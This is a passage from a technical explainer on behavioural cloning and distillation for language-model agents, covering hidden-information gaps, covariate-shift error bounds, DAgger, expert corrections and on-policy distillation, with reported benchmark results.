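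This is good evidence that interference causes forgetting, but weaker evidence about unsupported assertions. Their test counts wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, whereas the ticket clone makes claims about information it never had. A model might also learn to answer confidently about strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" without doing the same for ordinary names. Both mechanisms can operate together, and the refusals in Becker and colleagues' work are hard to explain by forgetting alone.

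### A teacher with the answer in its prompt

A privileged teacher is one with extra information in its prompt. It lets experimenters vary what the expert knows while using the same network for expert and learner. Hossain and colleagues studied this in on-policy self-distillation (the next section explains on-policy distillation in general). The learner attempts a mathematics problem, and a copy of the original model with the written solution in its prompt scores every token of the attempt. The imitation gap applies here too, because the learner never sees the solution.

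They cut the learner's attempts off at various points and had the model continue from there with different extra information. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer, for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Extra information | After a failed attempt's opening | After a successful attempt's opening |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 77 | 99 |
| Final answer only | 61 | 98 |
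| Solution to another problem | 32 | 91 |
| None | 37 | 95 |

The teacher's advantage is almost entirely on attempts that were going wrong, where it depends on information the learner lacks. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the advantage on failed attempts was smaller, at 67% against 50%. The gap depends on the learner, because a stronger one can work out more of the solution from the problem.

Hossain and colleagues therefore trained only on attempts that reached the right answer, and replaced the teacher's written solution with another of the learner's attempts. Across three mathematics competitions, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score by 3.2 points, while the usual method raised it by 0.1. The difference for the smallest model was only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

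The imitation gap may not be the main reason for the improvement. In the smallest model's ordinary training, 62% of attempts reached the length limit without giving an answer, so the new method also provided many more examples of how to finish. The usual method also helped larger models less, although their gap seems to be smaller. Evidence from other work is mixed. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, cites work that found distillation most useful on incorrect attempts. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) found that much of the improvement occurs even when the teacher has no reference solution.

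### Copying the teacher's certainty

A teacher that can see the answer is always confident in it, and a student model can learn that confidence without learning what the teacher knows. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, asked models to state their confidence after each answer. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with a privileged teacher on science questions reported an average confidence of 97% but answered 49% correctly.

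The model was already overconfident before this form of training, which has been blamed for severe overconfidence. Before training, its stated confidence was 90% and its accuracy 31%, a gap of 59 points. Training narrowed the gap to 48 points, but on tool-use tasks it stayed at about 32. The training raised the model's stated confidence without making it realistic.

The remedy keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but replaces the confidence statement with the model's own success rate over several attempts at the question. On tool use, this lowered average confidence from 99.6% to 69.9%, within a point of the model's accuracy. On science questions, it overcorrected, leaving confidence about 12 points below accuracy.

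### A learner that stops looking

The ticket clone could have asked the customer about the fault, but the expert never needed to ask, so the recordings contain no example of asking. In *Look Before You LEAP*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a version of this problem in models that answer questions about small details in images. The teacher receives an enlarged crop of the important area, while the learner receives the whole image. That area typically takes up 68% of the teacher's visual tokens and 1.1% of the learner's.

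Four published 4-billion-parameter models trained in this way scored higher than their base model on standard tests of fine detail, but they also agreed with false claims about images 14 to 28 points more often. The base model used its zoom tool on every question, while the trained models used it on between 7% and 59% of questions. When zooming was optional, having the tool lowered the trained models' accuracy, though it had raised the base model's by 9.5 points. The trained models could still find the right area when required to zoom.

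Dai and colleagues' method, LEAP, trains the model to search the image as well as to answer the question. It rewards zoom requests that overlap the teacher's crop, and it trains the model to zoom on questions it tends to get wrong without zooming. The teacher guides only the answer. The 4-billion-parameter LEAP model used the zoom tool on 87% of questions and averaged 82.2% on six tests, compared with 80.5% for the best of the four earlier models. On one test, it did as well with its own crops as with the correct ones. Learning to zoom removed only part of the problem, because the model still agreed with false claims 10 points more often than the base model.

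### When privileged information helps

Robert and Qader borrow from robotics the useful rule that privileged information is safe when the learner can reconstruct it from what it observes once deployed. They cite a self-driving experiment in which one agent learned to drive with an exact map of the surrounding traffic, and a second agent with only a camera learned by imitating the first. The imitation worked because the camera showed most of what the map contained.

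Agents that use tools can often recover the missing facts too. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded a stronger model's successful tool calls and discarded its reasoning. They put these calls, or hints based on them, in the prompt of a model acting as teacher, and trained the same model to act without them. After the hint is gone, the model can still look up a customer's details with a tool. Their method also uses reinforcement learning, so the hints help the model find successful attempts it would otherwise rarely produce.

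With an 8-billion-parameter model, versions of this method completed 41% to 44% of travel-planning tasks, compared with 32% for cloning the stronger model's actions and full reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning. The difference was much smaller in simulated customer service for a shop, at 30% to 31% against 29%. The method generally worked less well with hints that greatly changed the teacher's behaviour, which fits the imitation gap. But a version that penalised the learner for departing from the teacher during the learner's own attempts often did best with the most detailed hints, so there is no simple rule for how much to reveal.

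The kind of extra information the teacher has also matters. Robert and Qader describe a comparison in which a larger teacher trained a smaller learner, which then took a general-knowledge test. The learner scored 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when it had the final answer and 71.3 when it had step-by-step hints. A bare answer gives the learner little it can reproduce, but hints may lead the teacher to show a method the learner can follow without them. The gains from hints may not last, however. In *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), giving hints to only the teacher or only the learner improved performance slightly early in training, but performance later declined.

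### Repairing the demonstrations

The simplest fix is to put the missing information in the context. In the ticket example, the developer could add a transcript of the phone call to each training example. This works only if the finished agent will also receive a transcript.

If the agent can obtain the information itself, the demonstrations should show how. An expert who starts with only the ticket text would have to question the customer or check a log before choosing a tool, and the learner could copy that. A developer who uses a model as the expert can arrange this by giving it the same context as the learner. If the expert must have extra information, rewarding the learner for finding the evidence can teach the missing step, as in LEAP.

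The remaining option is to drop the steps that depend on hidden information. The safer way to do this is to end the example before the first action that depends on the hidden fact, and to resume only after an observation has revealed it. Masking only the choice of tool would not be enough, because the choice would stay in the history and the model would still learn from the next turn that running tool A means the ticket is type A. The check for unrevealed facts in *From Patches to Trajectories* applies a similar principle to software repairs.

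Becker and colleagues had a model remove individual claims that the learner didn't know from each training answer, or replace the answer with a refusal if too little remained. In biographies, this raised the share of supported claims from 36% to 56% but halved the number of supported claims. The learner also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

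A developer can find the affected steps by comparing the probability a capable model assigns to each expert action with and without the hidden information. If the information makes an action much more probable, this suggests that the learner would have to guess. The average rise in log-probability over many steps gives a rough estimate of the imitation gap. The comparison requires a record of what the expert knew, which is usually available when the hidden information was in a teacher model's prompt but not when it was in a person's memory.

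## Errors that build up away from the expert's path

Even a learner that sees everything the expert saw will sometimes choose a different action. During training, these errors don't affect later steps, because teacher forcing keeps the expert's actions in the history. In use, the environment responds to the learner's own actions. If the expert never made the same mistake, the demonstrations don't cover what follows. For a language-model agent, this covariate shift affects both the environment, which may now contain a wrongly edited file, and the context, which now contains the agent's own reasoning and commands.

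### The cost of one mistake

Suppose a clone makes a mistake on 1% of its turns. The chance of getting through 50 turns without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so about 39% of attempts contain at least one mistake.

The effect of an error depends on whether the agent can recover from it. In the calendar repair, opening the wrong file wastes a turn or two, but overwriting the only copy of a file may ruin the attempt. The table gives the average number of wasted turns per attempt under three assumptions.

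| After a mistake | 50-turn task | 100-turn task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loses only that turn | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The agent needs three turns to recover | about 1.5 | about 3 |
| The agent never recovers | 10.9 | 37.2 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the loss if the agent can recover, but more than triples it if the agent can't.

### Where the square of the horizon comes from

The horizon, T, is the number of turns in the task. Suppose each turn has a cost between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's at turn t of a recorded trajectory, and let ε be the average of εₜ over all T turns.

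Until their first disagreement, the learner and the expert are in the same situations and pay the same costs. The chance that they have parted by turn t is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ, which is never more than Tε. Once they have parted, the learner may pay up to 1 more than the expert on every turn. Adding this up over T turns gives

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give this bound and point out that some problems really do show quadratic growth. They cite a sequence-prediction example in which the predictor errs at rate ε when it receives the correct previous output. With an error rate of 1%, their formula gives about 9.4 expected mistakes over 50 steps when the predictor has to rely on its own outputs.

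The bound improves if the learner is accurate in the situations it reaches itself. Suppose it disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the turns in its own attempts, and that one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost over T turns is then at most uTε. The proof compares attempts in which the expert takes over from the learner after different numbers of turns. Delaying the handover by one turn adds at most u, and only if the two would have acted differently on that turn. Adding up these costs over all T turns gives the bound.

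If the expert can undo a mistake within a few turns, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to T. If mistakes are permanent, u can be as large as T, and the bound on the loss is quadratic in T even for a learner trained on the situations its own actions lead to.

### When length need not matter

The classical bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead ask how far the learner will fall short of the expert after training on n demonstrations. With J now standing for expected total reward, their bound is

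J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R log(2N/δ) / n

Here R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of policies the learner could represent, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The horizon doesn't appear anywhere. The result depends on these assumptions:

- One of the policies the learner can represent is exactly the expert's.
- Training finds the policy with the lowest log loss, which is the ordinary cloning loss.
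- The same parameters choose the action at every turn, so a longer task doesn't require a larger set of policies.
- The total reward has a fixed maximum, such as 1 for solving the task, however many turns the task takes.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

The proof measures error over whole trajectories rather than single turns. The learner and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point is the same whichever of them is acting. The whole-trajectory error rate measured on the recordings therefore does not grow when the learner acts on its own. A disagreement lowers the total reward by at most R, and the chance of one falls in proportion to 1/n.

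This is consistent with the earlier calculation, which kept the error rate at 1% per turn as the task grew longer. Longer demonstrations contain more decisions to learn from. If disagreements are spread evenly over the turns, a learner trained on the same number of demonstrations must have a lower error rate per turn when those demonstrations are longer.

The result is weaker under other assumptions. If every turn can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon. If the expert also acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T². For a language model, N is so large that the formula gives no usable number, but it does show which factors matter.

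Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on cloning for every set of policies. Such a method can still do better than cloning on particular problems. For example, the expert's first move may be hard to imitate while the correction for a wrong first move is simple. Only a learner that makes the wrong move and asks the expert for help learns the correction.

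Their experiments partly match the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and kept the expert's total reward constant. The clones' shortfall did not grow with the horizon. In a third task, a small transformer had to close a series of brackets in the right order, and the shortfall grew with the length of the sequence. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which has to be more complex for longer sequences. As evidence, they show that the expert's weights grew larger, though this is only an indirect measure of complexity. Software repairs probably resemble the bracket task more than the walking task, because a repair that takes 100 turns is usually a harder problem than one that takes 10.

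### An expert the learner cannot match

The assumption that the learner can represent the expert's policy is the least likely to hold. A small model usually can't reproduce everything a much larger one does, and no model can reproduce choices that depend on information missing from its context.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can grow with the number of steps, T, when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy exactly. The paper uses the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to measure how far a policy's trajectories are from the expert's. Suppose the best policy the learner can represent is at distance d. Ordinary cloning may choose a worse one, at a distance of the order of T × d, up to a ceiling. In next-token prediction each token counts as a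 step, so T for a long software repair could be in the tens of thousands.

Minimising the log loss can select the wrong policy. In an extreme case, one policy copies the expert almost perfectly but gives zero probability to an action the expert takes once in a million turns. If that action appears in the data, the policy's loss is infinite. A mediocre policy that gives every action some probability has a finite loss, so training selects it instead. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance can grow with the horizon even when every policy gives reasonable probabilities to all actions.

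The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this growth, but the known method for using it requires an optimisation that is impractical for large models. Changing the loss helps, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that training on any loss that sums separate terms for each step can produce a policy worse than the best available one by a factor of order T. This includes the losses used by methods that consult the expert during training, so the repairs described below do not remove the worst case. It is unknown how often real agents come near it.

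### A noisy expert

The expert may also make mistakes. A language model that samples its tokens will sometimes pick a bad one, even if its most probable token is nearly always right. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this with an expert that follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. The learner aims to match the good policy without the noise.

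They prove that learning from recordings alone can then require a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the horizon, roughly in proportion to (1 − η)^−(T+2). At a noise level η of 5%, this factor is about 14 for T = 50 steps and about 32,000 for T = 200. This worst case holds even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works. An intuitive reason is that noise-free recordings become very rare as the horizon grows. At 5% noise, about 8% of 50-step recordings are clean, compared with fewer than 1 in 25,000 of those with 200 steps. If a single bad step leads somewhere the good policy never goes, the rest of that recording contains little information about the good policy.

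If the learner chooses its own actions and asks the noisy expert what to do in each situation, the number of attempts it needs grows at most with T². In some cases it does not grow at all, such as when the good policy is deterministic and moderate noise is spread thinly over many actions.

The experiments involve single answers rather than agents. In one, a small transformer added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With a noise-free expert, ordinary cloning learned fastest. The noisy expert had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token, and after its first error it wrote only noise. With this expert, cloning learned nothing. Neither did standard on-policy distillation, which lets the learner act for itself, even after more than a million queries to the expert. The version of distillation that Sriraman and colleagues derived from their theory reached perfect accuracy.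 The main difference is that the learner always writes its most probable token while collecting data, instead of sampling at random.

This is much more noise than a competent teacher would produce. The learner in the theory also does not know which recordings succeeded, whereas developers of software agents usually run tests and discard the failures. The exponential result is a reason to be careful with long demonstrations that nobody can check, but it does not predict how a clone trained on filtered demonstrations will perform.

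### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

The classic repair for covariate shift is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Ross and colleagues describe it as follows.

1. Record the expert and train a learner on the recordings.
2. Let the learner act. In early rounds, the expert can choose some of the actions, so that a poor learner doesn't spend all its time in situations that a better one would never reach.
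3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each situation that came up.
4. Add these answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new learner on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the learner that does best in validation.

The loss is still the ordinary one for imitating the expert's action, but the situations come from a different source, so the context now includes the learner's mistakes. Counterfactual teaching, the remedy for self-delusion in the previous section, collects its data in the same way.

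After roughly uT rounds, at least one of the learners has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest loss any single policy could reach on all the situations collected. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A deep network's loss isn't strongly convex, so the guarantee is only a guide for language models.

A practical drawback of DAgger for agents is that the harness runs the learner's action, not the one the expert suggests, so nobody finds out whether the expert's suggestion would have worked. In software repair, for example, the final tests check the result of the learner's actions, so they can't be used to filter the expert's suggestions.

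### Letting the expert take over partway

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, avoid this drawback by letting the expert finish the task. Their method works like this:

1. Choose a turn between 0 and 30 at random.
2. Let the learner work on the repair until that turn.
3. Rewrite the history in the expert's format, including the system prompt and the tool calls, and let the expert continue. The expert receives no notice that another model wrote the earlier turns.
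4. Run the tests, and keep only the attempts that pass. Discard any that the learner finished before the handover.
5. Train on the expert's turns. The learner's turns stay in the context with a loss mask of 0, just as a faulty expert turn can.

In one example, the learner spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert then found the bug and wrote, tested and submitted a fix. An ordinary demonstration would not have shown how to continue after 29 wasted turns.

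Lauffer and colleagues started with learners already trained by behavioural cloning. The 32-billion-parameter learner had trained on 2,000 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also provided the expert corrections. The table shows the learner's score on SWE-bench Verified after further training.

| Further training of the 32B learner | Tasks resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| About 2,000 full expert trajectories | 34.4 |
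| 961 corrections and 961 full trajectories | 39.0 |
| 3,000 full expert trajectories | 36.0 |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full trajectories | 40.0 |

With about 2,000 trajectories, replacing half of them with corrections gave a relative gain of 13%. A 7-billion-parameter learner with a 32-billion-parameter open model as its expert reached 20.8%, a relative gain of 14% over ordinary cloning. On SWE-bench Lite, corrections raised the smaller learner's score from 13.3% to 17%.

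The comparisons for the larger learner use nearly equal numbers of trajectories, and the corrections supply fewer training tokens because the learner's turns don't count towards the loss. But the two kinds of data come from different tasks, and producing a correction also takes computing time for the learner's part of the attempt. The advantage of 4 to 5 points is larger than the difference of about 1 point that Slinko and colleagues saw between identical training runs on similar data. This is fairly good evidence that corrections help, at least when mixed with full demonstrations. In early tests, the mixture worked better than either kind of data alone.

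The best time for the expert to take over is less certain. Lauffer and colleagues trained three learners on equal numbers of corrections, with the expert taking over early, midway or late. The learners scored 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% respectively. The largest difference is eight tasks out of 500, which could easily be due to chance.

### Measuring the drift

Lauffer and colleagues also tried to measure covariate shift directly. They had Claude, the expert, and two of its clones attempt each of 10 repair tasks 50 times. They then used another model to convert the history at each turn into a list of numbers, and compared the clones' histories with Claude's. The distance between the clones' histories and Claude's fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. The distance between random groups of Claude's attempts stayed very low.

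This confirms that the clones end up with different histories from the expert's, but not that the difference causes failures. A history contains everything written so far, so small differences in style also accumulate, and a clone might take a different route that works just as well.

### Loops, and training on the learner's own successes

Keeping only trajectories that passed the tests was not enough, because some tasks are so easy that an agent can loop for many turns and still solve them. Lauffer and colleagues therefore also removed any trajectory that repeated the same action with the same arguments three times in a row, or that had 20 or more file-reading commands in a row.

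The filter removed 8.5% of the smaller learner's trajectories and 3.6% of the larger one's. Without it, the larger learner scored 36.4% instead of 40.0%. The smaller one scored 11% instead of 17% on SWE-bench Lite, and the 11% was lower than its score before the extra training. A looping trajectory can have a large effect because it contributes many nearly identical actions to the loss.

Training on its own actions also harmed the larger learner. When it trained on its own turns as well as the expert's, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, which removed nearly all of the benefit. Training only on its own complete attempts, filtered for success and repetition, severely lowered its performance. The smaller learner was hardly affected in either case. Pan and colleagues had likewise seen no benefit from training a model on its own successes.

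The reason isn't clear. The learner's successful runs may include poor decisions, but an expert's do too, and the filter should have removed the worst loops.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Correction to Mastery*, nevertheless train a learner on attempts it mostly wrote itself. A teacher finds the first critical error in a failed attempt and replaces that one step, and the learner continues from there. If the learner goes wrong again, the teacher corrects it again, up to five times. Attempts that end in success become training data. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter learner performed about as well as its 72-billion-parameter teacher on 12 tests of mathematics, question answering and web search. The reinforcement learning may account for much of this performance, so the result doesn't show whether imitating the corrected attempts is safe for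 software agents.

### Mixing learner and teacher turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original algorithm. At every turn of a repair, the teacher writes the action it would take, and the harness randomly picks either this action or the learner's to run. The teacher's share of the actions run starts high and falls towards zero over rounds of training. The learner always trains on the teacher's action, whichever one the harness runs.

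The early rounds therefore contain mostly sensible attempts, and later rounds increasingly resemble what the learner will do in use. A second version has one handover per attempt, as in expert corrections, but also trains on the teacher's answers for the turns before the handover.

The learners were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B. All three ran in the OpenHands harness. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved.

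| Training | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Cloning of successful trajectories | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| One handover per attempt | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3 | 29.8 |

These scores cover 466 of the 500 tasks, because the others would not build. For the smaller learner, turn-by-turn mixing resolved about 20 more tasks than cloning, and for the larger one about 30 more. Its lead over on-policy distillation was 17 or 18 tasks at each size. On 100 further tasks from the same source as the training data, that lead was only one task for the smaller learner and three for the larger one.

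The comparison between the imitation methods is fairly even, because they started from the same models and used the same collection of training tasks. Reinforcement learning used only 293 of those tasks, so its poor result is weak evidence about the method. Li and colleagues also compared the 4B learners at equal numbers of training samples. After 3,000 samples, turn-by-turn mixing solved 20 of a fixed set of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and on-policy distillation solved 13. With more samples, mixing reached 26, while cloning peaked at 20 and then slipped to 19. However, the methods use different resources for the same number of samples, since mixing needs an answer from the teacher at every turn and a working environment in every round.

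They also measured how far the learner's token probabilities were from the teacher's in situations the learner reached itself. For the cloned learner, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and later rose to 0.126. With mixing, it stayed near 0.10. This result fits the covariate-shift explanation better than the distance between histories does, because it compares what the two models would do in the same situation. However, overfitting to the recordings could also produce the late rise.

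### Scoring the learner's own tokens

In on-policy distillation, the learner writes everything and the teacher only scores it. The usual loss is

L = E[Σₖ KL(π(· | cₖ) ‖ q(· | cₖ))]

where the contexts cₖ come from the learner's own attempts, π is the learner's distribution over the next token and q is the teacher's. Many implementations estimate this from the one token the learner wrote, using the score

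rₖ = log q(wₖ | cₖ) − log π(wₖ | cₖ)

Training makes a token more probable if its score is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose the learner begins a command with `find`, and that it gave this token a probability of 0.8 while the teacher gives it 0.2. The score is −1.39, so training makes `find` less likely in that context.

The score doesn't show what the teacher would have written instead. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain that lowering one token's probability raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If the teacher gives `grep` a high probability but the learner gives it a very low one, the learner's probability for `grep` barely rises. Comparing the two models' probabilities across the whole vocabulary solves this, but requires much more output from the teacher.

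On-policy distillation also reverses the direction of the divergence that cloning minimises. It penalises a learner for doing things the teacher wouldn't, whereas cloning penalises it heavily for neglecting anything the teacher does. A small learner that can't reproduce all of a teacher's approaches will therefore tend to spread its probability across them under cloning, and to concentrate it on one or a few under on-policy distillation.

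The teacher can also suffer from covariate shift, because it has to judge histories it would never have written. Song and Zheng cite work on mathematics in which a teacher continued the learner's solutions less accurately as the learner's part grew longer, which fits the effect of planted errors described earlier. A weak learner also spends its early attempts in situations so bad that even good advice helps little. Li and colleagues say this is why on-policy distillation learned more slowly at first than their method.

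Training a model on situations it reaches itself in one kind of task can still make it worse at another. Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in this way on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Its success rate on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, fell from 41.5% to 6.6%. In 55.8% of conversations, the trained model asked the user for information or permission, then made a tool call that depended on it without waiting for a reply. In one case it asked for a user ID and, in the same turn, looked up an example ID copied from the tool's definition.

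In ALFWorld, every observation follows from an action, so the model never had to wait for a person to reply. On τ²-bench, the teacher rarely asked and acted in the same turn, so the learner had not simply copied the habit of doing both. Training on both kinds of task raised the τ²-bench score to 68.9%. Some transfer was helpful. Training on mathematics with a code tool raised the ALFWorld score from 12.9% to 40.2% and the τ²-bench score from 41.5% to 51.0%.

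### What each method needs from the teacher

| Method | Who acts during data collection | What the teacher provides | Is a text-only teacher enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | The teacher | Complete attempts, recorded once | Yes |
| DAgger | Mostly the learner | An action for every situation the learner reaches | Yes |
| Expert corrections | The learner, then the teacher | The rest of the attempt after the handover | Yes |
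| Turn-by-turn mixing | Either, chosen at each turn | An action at every turn, whether or not the harness runs it | Yes |
| One-step correction | Mostly the learner | The location of the first critical error, and a replacement for that step | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | The learner | A probability for each token the learner writes | No |

Only cloning can use an expert who is no longer available. The other methods need a teacher that is available during training and can interpret the learner's mistakes. On-policy distillation usually also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Comparing the two models' probabilities is simplest when both divide text into the same tokens. Expert corrections suit a commercial model better, since it only has to continue a task, and the tests can check the result.

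### How these agents compare with others

These software agents all score well below the best ones. Ahmad and colleagues' best clone, with 30 billion parameters, reached 61.7% on SWE-bench Verified, and the models it copied score higher. Li and colleagues compare their results with published agents of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the strongest of which scored 36.6%.

More and better demonstrations can matter more than the choice of method. Tao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter clone, trained on about 14,000 demonstrations, resolved 42.2% of tasks, compared with 29.8% for Li and colleagues' best learner of the same size. The teachers and training tasks differed, so these results don't show which method is better. Neither group has tested whether corrections would still add 4 points to a clone that already resolves 60% of the tasks. Such a clone makes fewer mistakes to learn from, but the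 tasks it still fails may be the long ones where recovering from mistakes matters most.

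## What demonstrations can and cannot teach

Better data and expert corrections reduce a clone's errors, but there are also doubts about what demonstrations can teach at all. Four possible objections are each partly right: that a clone learns only fixed responses, that it can't learn what other actions would have done, that it can't exceed its expert, and that it learns only the skill in the demonstrations.

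### Fixed responses, or a way of finding out

Some clones learn fixed responses. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained language models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A search program supplied the expert moves, which were named "up", "down", "left" and "right" in every training prompt. After training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary puzzles, but it solved none when the prompt was changed to require 1 for up, 2 for down and so on. Lin and colleagues then kept such instructions in the prompt but made the game accept only the original words, and the model solved 93%. It had learned to ignore the instructions because they never varied during training. In a second training set, each example renamed the moves with four random words, which were listed in the prompt. Training on this set raised success with numbered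 moves to 89%.

Other clones learn a procedure that works in new situations. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small agents on recordings of an expert doing experiments. Each episode had a new network of causes and effects among five variables, A to E. The expert set each variable once and saw what changed, then chose the action that would most increase a named variable. D never affected E in the training networks, even indirectly, but the strongest influence on E in the test networks ran through D. The clones still earned close to the maximum reward. Their choices matched the expert's better than they matched simple rules, such as repeating whatever had given the highest value or relying on correlations.

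The clones had therefore learned how to use the results of an experiment, and could do so for a causal link that appeared in none of their training data. The expert's order of experiments didn't depend on the network, so its choices revealed no hidden information. This avoids the problem in the support-desk example, where the expert's choice of tool revealed the type of fault.

The result depends on demonstrations that include experiments, an agent that can experiment after training, and varied training data. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the experiments with passive observation in both training and testing, the agents did much worse. The original training data covered 1,277 network structures. Agents trained on 428 structures generalised less well, and those trained on 195 overfitted and generalised poorly.

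In a harder task, agents saw images and had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. They learned this much better when they also trained to predict a written explanation of each result. Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, with four example games in its prompt and no fine-tuning. The model could solve games where the rewarded feature had never been the right one in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. It also did worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer. Some of those prompts never showed two failed experiments in a row, so the model had no example of how to continue after them.

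These tasks are much simpler than software repair. They have a handful of variables and possible experiments, whereas an agent looking for a bug has to decide what could be relevant and how to test it. Lampinen and colleagues expect that agents will develop more robust strategies if they also learn from their own actions.

### What the other actions would have done

A recording shows what followed the expert's action, but not what would have followed a different one. A pretrained model may be able to predict some of those other outcomes, and demonstrations that contain mistakes show a few more, but ordinary cloning adds no systematic evidence about them.

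In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang and colleagues collect that evidence without a reward or further help from the expert. At each point in an expert's recording, they try several other actions in the environment and record the immediate results. The learner proposes some of these actions, and the rest are picked at random from those permitted.

The first method, implicit world modelling, trains the learner to predict what each action leads to. If A′ is an alternative action in context c, and O′ is its result, the loss is

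L = − Σ log p(O′ | c, A′)

The same network then trains on the expert's actions in the usual way. ActObs also trains on observations, but only those that followed the expert's actions.

The second method, self-reflection, shows the model the expert's action, the alternatives and all their results, and asks it to explain why the expert's action was better. The learner then trains to write the explanation R and the expert's action A from the original context:

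L = − Σ log p(R, A | c)

In an online shop, for example, the explanation might be that a red shirt costs $30 when the customer's limit is $20.

Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with plain imitation in eight environments, using three models and the same number of training steps. The table gives results for the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are success rates in percent, except for web search, which is scored by overlap with the correct answer.

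| Environment | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (web search) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
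| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation with every model in every environment, by between 0.6 and 18.4 points. Some of the gains are tiny, and the 4-point gain on function calling appears to amount to only three tasks, but their consistency is strong evidence that the extra experience helps. The advantage also held on unfamiliar tasks. On ALFWorld tasks outside the training distribution, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.3% after imitation and 78.1% after world modelling.

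Seeing the results seems to matter. When the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing alternatives or their results, training on those reasons lowered its WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0%. Using direct preference optimisation to train it to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives gave a score of 53.1%, but training became unstable soon afterwards.

In self-reflection, the model writes its explanation after seeing what happened, so the explanation can include information from later steps. In one published customer-service example, the explanation includes the user ID that the next tool call returns. Training on such text teaches the learner to state facts it can't know yet, a problem described earlier for other experts with hidden information. Filtering the explanations for unrevealed facts might improve the method.

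The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. On WebShop, reinforcement learning raised the imitation-trained Llama-3.1-8B from 47.3% to 80.5%, while the versions trained with world modelling and self-reflection reached 91.4% and 89.8%. The original model, trained with reinforcement learning but without demonstrations, reached only 0.8%. The differences were smaller on ALFWorld, where the final scores were 93.8% for imitation, 97.7% for world modelling and 98.5% for self-reflection.

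Both methods need a working environment, and they explore only one step away from the expert's path. The learner sees the error message after one wrong click, but not the situation ten turns later. DAgger and expert corrections can reach such later situations.

### Doing better than the expert

The ideal clone takes each action as often as its expert did, so it might seem unable to do better. But developers can use a clone's probabilities differently from the way the expert acted. The simplest way is to lower the sampling temperature τ, which changes the policy to

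π_τ(A | c) ∝ π(A | c)^(1/τ)

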